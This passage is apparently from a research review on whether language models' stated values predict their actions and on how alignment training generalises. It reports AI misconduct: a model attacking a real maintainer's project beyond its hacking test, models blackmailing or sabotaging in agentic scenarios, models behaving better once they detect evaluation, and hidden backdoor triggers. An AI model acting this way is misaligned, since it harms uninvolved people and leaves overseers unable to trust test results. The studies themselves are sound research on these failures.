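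The choices are harder to interpret. All ten models chose almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.99, and the people's average choices matched the models' average just as closely. Such close agreement would be surprising if the choices mainly reflected the chooser's values. More likely, actions written to express some values were better advice than actions written to express others. An action written to express power, for example, is seldom the best way to settle a family quarrel. Individual people differed widely, though, so the questions did leave some room for personal values.

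A gap may also arise if a choice depends on planning as well as values. The 2026 study *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* avoids this problem by looking only at the last round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for. The researchers fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the outcomes of the games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. For the partner's payoff and the environment, the size of the error depended on the game and the model.

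Stated preferences do predict some choices. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user who could not decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred. The answers may have agreed because leisure activities are much more specific than values such as care or justice, so both questions were about the same things.

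### Advice, and whether reasoning first helps

People usually ask chatbots for advice in their own words instead of offering them two options. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) therefore compares the values models state with the advice they write in 4,941 scenarios. For each scenario, the model first indicated whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote the advice, and two other models judged which values the advice encouraged or discouraged. This is fairer than comparing the advice with values stated in the abstract, because both answers concern the same case.

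Rakshit and colleagues also had the models reason in four steps before giving advice. The table shows how well the advice matched the stated values in 500 of the scenarios. A perfect match would score 1, and random labels scored about 0.30.

| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
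| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning lowered the score in three of the four models. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", meaning reasoning that appeals to principles without making the resulting action fit them better.

The mismatch was smaller than it appears from the scores. Rakshit and colleagues also counted the steps between the two sets of labels, where going from "encourage" to "neutral" is one step and from "encourage" to "discourage" is two. They divided the total by 20, the largest possible for ten values. GPT-4o's average of 0.169 for direct advice therefore means a difference of about 3.4 steps per scenario. Reasoning raised this to about 3.6.

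Many of these steps could come from omissions, because advice that did not mention a value counted as neutral towards it. A model that said it would encourage tradition, achievement and security but wrote only about security would be two steps off without having contradicted itself. The judges' agreement with human readers was also imperfect, at about 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

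Values such as power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its final advice. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to express only socially acceptable values. But good deliberation also involves considering things and rejecting them, so these omissions are weak evidence that the reasoning had no effect on the advice.

### Letting models answer "it depends"

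Most of these studies used forced choice, which makes a model express a preference even if it has none. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects the results. They gave 24 models Chiu and colleagues' values and dilemmas, and in some versions also let the models answer that the options were equal or that it depended.

| When stating values | In the dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
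|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Could abstain | Forced choice | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Could abstain | Could abstain | Near zero or negative for many models |

The same model can therefore seem to ignore its stated values or to follow them fairly closely, depending on which answers the researchers allow.

Mahajan and colleagues think that letting models abstain removes weak preferences. Suppose a model firmly prefers truthfulness to creativity but has no preference between respect and justice. If it must choose between respect and justice, a detail of the wording may decide the answer, and that answer still moves both values in the ranking. If the model can abstain, only its firmer preferences count. Every model abstained on at least 48.2% of the general questions, so forced choice would have recorded many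 preferences that the models did not express when they could abstain.

Some of the increase from 0.2 to 0.7 may also come from the new wording, if the forced version kept the wording used by Chiu and colleagues. They had asked which value was more important, or which the model acted on in practice. The new questions asked which value should take priority when the two conflict, which is closer to what happens in a dilemma. Testing both wordings with and without the extra answers would show whether the wording mattered.

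When models could abstain only while stating their values, the choices of more capable models tended to agree more closely with their stated values. Across the 16 models with a capability score, the rank correlation between capability and agreement was 0.58. When models could never abstain, it was −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero. The first result suggests that stated values may become more informative as models improve, but the evidence is thin, because the correlation computed from the scores themselves instead of their ranks was 0.42 and not statistically significant.

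The results in the last row of the table need a different interpretation because many models abstained in most of the dilemmas, and Mahajan and colleagues left abstentions out of the rankings. A model that abstained in 98% of the 3,000 dilemmas would leave only 60 decisions from which to rank 16 values. That is too few for a reliable ranking, so a correlation near zero would not show that the model had acted against its values.

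Some models may have no settled order of values, or training may have taught them to avoid taking sides. "It depends" is a sensible reply to a general question about privacy and truthfulness, but less sensible for a dilemma that already gives the details. An AI system that discovers faked test results will either report them or not. It therefore makes sense for a test meant to predict what a model will do to let the model abstain when stating its values but require a decision in the dilemmas.

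A model that is forced to choose can still choose arbitrarily. Repeating the test would not reveal this, because Mahajan and colleagues used settings that make a model give nearly the same answer each time it sees the same prompt. Rewording the dilemmas would reveal it, because a model with settled priorities should usually make the same choice when the wording changes but the stakes do not.

Models can have very consistent preferences in narrower areas. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes fitting a single ranking to each of seven models' choices between outcomes in one area at a time, such as animals or countries. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. But the study also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour, so a model with consistent preferences will not necessarily act on them.

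Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions and told it to always follow the higher-ranked value. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it consistently moved Claude models' choices further away. The models may have been unable to apply a list of 16 values. They may also have departed from a strict order because it would require them to prevent a trivial breach of the first value even if that caused a disastrous breach of the second.

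### An attack that the model called harmful

A model that answers a dilemma is still only stating what it would do. A case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, comes closer to how a model actually behaves.

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had internet access and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

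Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation to find out whether this mistake explained the attack. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary in up to 16 places to indicate that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

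With about four of the 16 edits that added information, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and was outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run, as often as it had without the added information.

An explicit ban had much more effect. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, though they were still concerned that it sometimes ignored the ban. The model usually obeyed the ban, but it did not act on facts that it could use, when asked, to work out that the attack was wrong. This difference matters for learned principles because they have to work where there is no direct instruction.

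It is less clear whether the model was indifferent to harming people or had persuaded itself that nobody real was involved. In its reasoning, it often called the maintainer simulated, sometimes on very poor grounds. For example, it took a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning", probably driven by the aim of completing the task.

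Motivated reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because the models often did not consider harm. Depending on the model, they reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. They may have answered direct questions about harm so much better than they acted because the questions mentioned harm and the task did not.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. As in the surveys, the size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

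### When a model recognises the test

As with the tests for bias, a comparison of words and actions is harder to interpret if the model detects that it is being tested. A question about values, such as "Which is more important to uphold?", is easy to recognise as a survey question. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models, like people, show social desirability bias in surveys. No study from 2026 appears to have tested how recognising a test changes the values a model states.

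A model's choices may be unusually good if it treats a scenario as a check on its conduct, but it may not protect the people in the scenario if it treats them as fictional.

Current models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 746 conversations and agent sessions, some from tests and some from real users. They scored the models by AUROC, roughly the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores don't measure how often a model would suspect a test unprompted or act on that suspicion.

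Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that money would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number and to a bad cause if it was below, or the reverse. Most models gave estimates that favoured the good cause, even though the user had asked for accuracy. Claude models often did this while insisting that they were being honest.

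The researchers then told some of the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation of their behaviour. The bias shrank greatly, almost disappearing in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversing in Gemini 3.1 Pro. A researcher who inferred these models' priorities from the estimates would reach different conclusions depending on whether the models had been told about the test. The warning may also have reminded the models to be careful, so a model's own suspicion that it is being tested could have a smaller effect.

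Models' ability to recognize tests also makes the apparent progress since Mythos 5 hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model could attack outsiders. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of such an attack in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Claude Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test of alignment in 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models suspected this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models have better priorities or are better at noticing when they are being tested.

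GPT-6 Astra attempted the final stage in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have behaved better if the consequences had seemed real.

Recognising a test can therefore hide a gap between a model's stated values and its actions, or make one appear where there is none. If a model recognises both the survey and the dilemmas as tests and gives approved answers to each, its two rankings will agree, whatever it does in real use. If it treats the dilemmas as fiction, the rankings may disagree even though it would follow its stated values when the stakes were real.

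Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has said the situation is simulated. The July incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 described the maintainer, who was a real person, as part of the exercise.

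## Experiments that train a model further and see what carries over

Suppose researchers train a model to tag some stories "blue" and others "green". In every blue story, somebody commits the sunk cost fallacy by putting more money into a hopeless project. In every green story, nobody has spent anything yet. The researchers then show the model a new story, in which a company has spent heavily on a half-built factory that is worth finishing, and goes on to finish it. The model will answer "green" if it has learned to tag the fallacy, and "blue" if it has learned to tag any project that continues after heavy spending. Both rules fit the training stories, so the answer depends on which distinction the model draws more readily, and that depends on what it had learned before this training.

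A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to extend limited examples in one way rather than another. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, roughly, no way of learning is better than any other when averaged over all the rules that could have produced the data. A learner can therefore do well only by favouring some rules, and the way it extends a few new examples can show which ones it favours.

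### The inductive bias probe, step by step

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe. The test starts with a *world model*, the tester's description of the hidden state behind the data. If the data are the moves of a board game, the hidden state is the arrangement of the pieces. φ(*x*) denotes the state behind an input *x*.

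Their simplest example is a counter on a line of five positions. It starts at position 1, and each move takes it one place right, one place left or nowhere. A network receives only the list of moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave the counter at position 2, so φ is 2 for both lists. The probe then works as follows:

1. Train the network to predict the next move in a large number of lists.
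2. Give each position a label, 0 or 1, at random.
3. Label 100 lists according to where they leave the counter, and train the network briefly on them.
4. Have the network label lists that were not among the 100.
5. Go back to the network from step 1, choose new labels, and repeat until there are 100 sets of answers.

The labels mean nothing, so the test is whether the network groups the lists by position. Vafa and colleagues use two scores. If *m*(*x*) is the label that the network gives to *x* after the brief training, the scores before rescaling are

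respecting state = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′))

distinguishing state = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′))

The scores for respecting state and for distinguishing states are both rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Neither score means much without the other, because a network that gave every input the label 1 would respect state perfectly but not distinguish states at all, and a network that answered at random would do the reverse.

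Vafa and colleagues ran the same probe on Othello, a two-player game played with black and white tiles on an 8 × 8 board. The network received only the list of squares played, and the hidden state was the whole board. The table shows the scores for a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, and an LSTM, an older type that reads a sequence one step at a time. As a control, they also gave the brief training to networks with no earlier training.

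| Network | Earlier training | Line: respects | Line: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | Predicting moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | None | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | Predicting moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

After learning to predict moves, both networks always ranked a legal move first in the line task, and did so more than 99% of the time in Othello. These predictions suggested that the networks tracked the positions of the counter and the tiles. But when the transformer was trained on something new, its answers for lists that ended at the same position on the line were only about halfway between random and perfectly consistent. In Othello, learning to predict moves did not improve the transformer's scores at all.

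### What the networks had learned about the board

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped boards by which moves were legal next, since that was all their training had required. Two different boards can allow the same moves. The transformer's distinguishing score was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves, and the other networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often misplaced tiles but still drew a board with the right legal moves. This resembles definition recall, in that the networks had learned what their training rewarded but not much about the boards that determined those moves.

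The low Othello scores are partly due to the random labels, and not only to a poor representation of the board. Two boards that differ by a single tile are as likely to have different labels as two boards with nothing in common. A network that represents the board well might reasonably treat the two similar boards alike, which would lower its distinguishing score.

The researchers also trained the networks on three more natural tasks, such as identifying which colour had more tiles on the board. The transformer got 95.6% right on that task if it had first learned to predict moves and 75.4% if it had not. Learning to predict moves first helped all five kinds of network on all three tasks, so they had learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

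Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores did better on these tasks. To compare them, they combined the two scores into one,

respecting / (1 − distinguishing)

and gave the size of each correlation without its sign. Calculating the correlations with accuracy from their published scores gives the same sizes, 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but all three are negative. The networks with higher combined scores did *worse*. The formula is partly to blame, because a network that answers almost at random has a distinguishing score close to 1, and the formula then divides by almost nothing. One untrained network respected state hardly at all (0.23) and still got by far the highest combined score, about 23. Even without that network, the correlations are negative. The probe may still measure something worth knowing, but these results do not show that it predicts how well a network will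 learn new tasks.

### A network that predicts orbits and gets gravity wrong

The physics experiment is easier to interpret because it tests for a real law. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, and his law also applied to problems other than orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

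They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

They then trained it briefly to predict the force on a planet. For the planets of our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test, they trained it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and used *symbolic regression*, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to describe its predictions for others. Newton's law is

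*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of the network's predictions, the program found

*F* ∝ (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/*r* + *m*₂)

The program that searched for a formula found a different one for each of five samples, and three of the five left out distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same network after the same training. A program that has to fit a formula to inaccurate predictions will find some formula, and a different one each time. The results are good evidence that the network was not using Newton's law, but weak evidence that it was using any of the five formulas the program found.

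A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass, because a heavy planet and a light one would follow nearly the same orbit even though the force on the heavy one is greater. This could have made the task impossible, so Vafa and colleagues included the true force at two points of every test orbit in the training data. The masses do not change along an orbit, so the network only had to work out how the force varied with distance. They also gave the true masses and positions to a very simple program, which predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this program's predictions all five times. The labelled examples were therefore sufficient for a learner that already had the right quantities, which the network lacked.

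Vafa and colleagues tried a smaller version on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models had surely read Newton's law many times. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with numbers attached to ten of them, and had to fill in the other 440 numbers. The prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces. In the prompt that the paper prints, multiplying each given number by the square of the planet's distance from the sun always gives about 0.0212. A solver who noticed this could find each missing number by dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance. Most of the models' answers were poor.

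The model may be able to state the law but not use it, or it may have failed to guess which law was relevant, which the test also required. A physics student might fail to recognise gravity in a column of unlabelled numbers. Repeating the test with the numbers labelled as forces would separate the two problems. The result is old, and current models are much better at this kind of calculation.

### A transformer that does learn the physics

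In their reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue that the orbit network failed because of how it received the planets' positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more alike to the network than distant ones, so it had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

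The network learned the tokens' coordinates only roughly. Liu and colleagues searched the original network's token embeddings for a direction that gave the true coordinate, and the best one accounted for 86% of the variation. In these embeddings, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. The force on a planet depends on its distance from the sun, so the network cannot compute the force without representing that distance accurately.

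More data improves the map, but more bins make it harder to learn. In small networks trained on simple waves, the unexplained variation grew in proportion to

*V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the amount of data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well, probably because small errors build up when a network predicts each position from its own earlier predictions. In the new experiments, such errors made the predicted planets fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. When a little random noise was added to the positions during training, the network learned to recover from its errors and predicted orbits better than the networks that used bins.

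The network still did not find Newton's force when it could use the last 100 positions. A probe could read the size and shape of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the force less well (about 0.9). When the network could use only the last two positions, the probe read the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

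Two positions are enough because of a standard approximation for motion over a short time Δ*t*:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

The network receives every part of this directly except the acceleration, which is proportional to the force for a planet of a given mass. With a hundred positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

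The formula also limits what the probe can show. It can be rearranged to give the acceleration by adding and subtracting three positions. If the network's activity contains the two positions it received and an accurate prediction of the third, a probe could recover the acceleration's direction and strength from them, even if the network had not calculated a force. A better test would be to suppress the part of the activity that represents the force, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

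The reply also made the physics easier. Every orbit in the main experiment had the same gravitational constant and sun, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues did not train their Newtonian network further on a few forces to see whether it extended them correctly, the test the original network had failed. They showed that a transformer can contain accurate information about the force under the right conditions, but nobody appears to have shown that such a network would use Newton's law on a new task.

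The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian one, because fitting a curve to a hundred points averages out errors. A developer choosing by accuracy would therefore pick the network that had not found the force. The summary of *From Kepler to Newton* for general readers says the key is a few simple assumptions that suit the physical world, rather than more data or larger models. But two-step memory is a fairly specific assumption, and the researchers chose it because they already knew Newton's law has this form.

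### Training a model on what to do, and on why

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a concept like honesty, which no equation can define, by training it on one kind of good conduct and evaluating it on another. If the improvement carries over to cases that have little in common with the training examples, the model has probably learned something more general than the responses it was trained on.

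In tests of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, an AI agent working for a company learned from emails that an employee planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The models sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing such behaviour through further training. It measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

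| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Surprisingly, the training in the second row removed less than a third of the misbehaviour, even though it used about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and the AI behaved well in every one. The examples in the third row were of the same kind, except that the AI usually discussed its values before declining. The comparison is fair, because results were similar when the researchers made the sets equal in size. Explaining the reasons therefore made a large difference, even though the behaviour in the examples was equally good.

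The last row bears most directly on learned principles. In these training examples, a user faced a dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to achieve something worthwhile, and the model only gave advice. The model had no tools, no goal of its own and no opportunity for blackmail. Its own conduct in the test still improved, with about a twenty-eighth as much training text.

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, training on the advice left misbehaviour at 19%, barely below where it started. The rewriting makes it harder to tell what the model learned, because it may have improved the reasoning or made the replies more consistent, more cautious or more deferential to authority.

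The differences were clearer outside the three scenarios. Training on similar temptations did not reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of behaviour, while the model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category for misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on cases like the test can be worse than useless to a developer. It removes the warning sign and leaves the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. (Those two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.)

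### Learning the constitution by heart

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories concerned blackmail.

The researchers were aware that a model might learn to recite the constitution without following it. To check, they compared many experimental models and found that those with better factual recall of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions and resorted to blackmail less often. This is encouraging, but the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved recall and conduct separately. Later reinforcement learning (training by reward) improved recall without improving scores on the open-ended questions, so the two did not always improve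 together.

The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and this gap remained even in Opus 4.5. In an earlier test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A person who has learned to be honest stays honest when called by the wrong name. These models seem to have learned, in part, how a character called Claude behaves, without fully applying it to themselves.

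### Rewarding good conduct in one field

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested transfer on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. In one example, a user asks whether a medical study the model mentioned earlier really exists, and a good reply plainly withdraws the claim. Each conversation came with criteria for scoring the reply, and the score served as the training reward.

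These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. A second model had the same amount of training without them. The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that others had built for other purposes, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model was significantly worse on three.

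The training data covered 12 fields, so some evaluations were bound to resemble it. The researchers therefore trained another model in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations. This model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. A model trained on every field except health and science improved on health evaluations.

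This is stronger evidence that the model learned something general than an improvement on similar conversations would be, but it does not show that the model learned honesty. Replies that admit uncertainty, mention risks and offer to correct mistakes will satisfy many scoring criteria, and a model could learn to write them as a style. The comparison model was also trained on standard data instead of the health conversations. Training it on the same conversations, with ordinary rewards for helpfulness, would show whether the reward for good conduct caused the improvement.

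To tell honesty from a cautious style, researchers need cases in which caution is misleading, such as the earlier example of a program that still fails two tests. The model can identify exactly what is wrong, so the cautious reply "There may be some remaining issues" leaves a false impression. A model that has learned honesty will name the two failing tests.

Jagadeesh and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a single disposition produces all good conduct. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations were only weakly related, with an average rank correlation of 0.11. If a single disposition were responsible, a model that did well on one evaluation would usually do well on the others.

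### Where the findings conflict

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that would improve a model's scores on public safety benchmarks. The agents worked on ten problems, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is more benefit elsewhere than Kutasov and colleagues' results would lead one to expect from training aimed at the test.

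The two studies differ in how varied their training was. Kutasov and colleagues' examples all had the same structure, in which an AI with a strong goal has an unethical way to achieve it. Chen and colleagues' agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which makes a trick that works on only one of them less useful. Similarly, the small VARC network found more reliable rules for puzzles when it had more examples. Chen and colleagues also report the best of many methods, and their goal was narrower, since reducing deception in new conversations requires less generality than reducing every kind of misconduct.

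Anthropic's view became less optimistic during 2026. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement by people who study the models' internals, not the result of a particular experiment, so it is hard to compare with percentages from experiments. But they can see more than outsiders can, and a company has little reason to exaggerate the failures of its own training.

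It also conflicts less with the May results than it seems to. Kutasov and colleagues had already found that the most obvious kind of training carried over badly, and that the better kind depended on a single rewriting step. Their successes came from smaller or older models and a limited set of tests.

OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile with Lindsey's statement, but an average gain of nine points on 53 evaluations could still leave large gaps. Even on new conversations of the kind it had trained on, the model scored 0.607 out of 1 after the training, up from 0.406. A developer might fairly call the overall results broad transfer, but someone who needs the model to be honest in a situation nobody anticipated would still have reason to worry.

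### What further training cannot show

Further training changes the model that researchers want to measure. If a model behaves better after reading three million tokens of ethical advice, it may have learned the principle from the advice, or already held it and needed only a reminder. The inductive bias probe reduces this problem by using very little data, but its scores depend on the amount, so none of them is the true score of the original network. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing states after ten examples, and 0.58 and 0.85 after 500.

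Comparing a trained network with an untrained one helps because any difference must come from the earlier training. Researchers cannot make this comparison with ethical advice, since an untrained language model could not read it. They could instead give the same advice to versions of a model from before and after its training in good conduct. If the later version needed much less advice to reach the same standard, that would be evidence that it had already learned part of the principle.

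Researchers can also train the model in the opposite direction. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, and the model previously trained in beneficial traits then behaved better on other evaluations than the comparison model. A principle that guides a model should be hard to dislodge this way, but so should a deeply ingrained habit, and the researchers say they have not yet isolated the cause.

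The tester also has to guess the rule before testing for it, a limit that Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. A low score shows that a network does not extend examples according to the proposed world model, but not what it does instead. They found the grouping by legal moves only because they thought of it and tested it separately. If Liu and colleagues are right about networks with long memories, a tester who proposed Newton's law would conclude that such a network did not understand orbits, while one who proposed Kepler's ellipses might conclude that it understood them very well.

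It is harder to guess which rule a model might have learned in place of a principle of conduct such as honesty, because nobody has a list of the possibilities. "Sound cautious", "agree with the constitution" and "behave well when the AI is called Claude" are all plausible, and a model following any one of them would pass some of the tests described here. Testing these alternatives is also hard for outside researchers. Vafa and colleagues could not retrain o3, Claude or Gemini, because the companies that own them keep them private.

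## Experiments that ask models to report or predict their own behaviour

A *self-report* is a model's answer to a question about its own behaviour or reasons. Asking a model what guides its choices takes much less work than inferring it from thousands of those choices. In some experiments, models have correctly described their own habits even though nothing in their training text described them. The gaps between models' stated values and their choices still give some reason to doubt self-reports.

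Psychologists have doubted people's self-reports for decades. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. The chatbots that recommended hotels also failed to report that a hotel's place in the list had affected their choice.

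Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by judging which causes are plausible, much as they would explain a stranger's. In another of their experiments, students read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it thought that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. The readers' reports about themselves were therefore no better than an outsider's guess. (The researchers picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the results don't show how often people are right.)

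A model's accurate self-report is evidence of self-knowledge only if an outsider with the same information could not have given the same answer.

### Habits that no training text described

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions, such as whether to take $50 for certain or get $100 half the time. In one version the right answer was always the riskier option, and in another it was always the safer one. The questions avoided words such as "risk" and "chance" and did not describe the habit being trained.

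The researchers then asked each model to describe its attitude to risk in one word. The model trained to take risks answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. The model trained to avoid risks always answered "cautious". The researchers also tested this indirectly, by telling each model that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse ones in French, then asking what photosynthesis is. Across seven questions, the models trained to take risks consistently described themselves as more risk-seeking than the models trained to avoid them.

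An outsider could not have guessed these answers, because the two models started out identical and differed only in their extra training. But when the researchers asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" was, the model tended to describe her as risk-seeking too, though less strongly. The training may therefore have made the model more likely to use words like "bold" about anyone, including itself. Adding examples in which other people chose normally almost removed the effect on its descriptions of others, even people who were not in the examples, but the model still described itself as risk-seeking.

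Betley and colleagues found similar results with a more complicated habit. They trained GPT-4o to steer conversations so that the user would say a particular word, such as "bark", which the model never used. The training conversations ended just before the user said it. Afterwards, the model could pick the word from a list of 100 with more than 90% accuracy. In another version, some of the conversations instructed the model to play a character called Quanta-Lingua, who had a different word. The model answered questions about Quanta-Lingua's aims about as well as questions about its own. It had learned how two characters behave, one of which it called "I", and learning this may not require special access to its own workings.

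Self-reports were less useful for detecting a hidden trigger. In one experiment, the word the model aimed for depended on a code in the user's message. The researchers asked whether the model's behaviour depended unusually on some feature of the message. Models with the trigger gave "yes" an average probability of 0.95, but models trained on the same conversations with unrelated codes gave it 0.75. If these are the chances of a "yes" and half of all models have a trigger, a "yes" raises the probability of a trigger only from 0.5 to 0.56, whereas a "no" lowers it to 0.17. The models with a trigger also could not name the code that set it off.

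### Reporting the weights behind a choice

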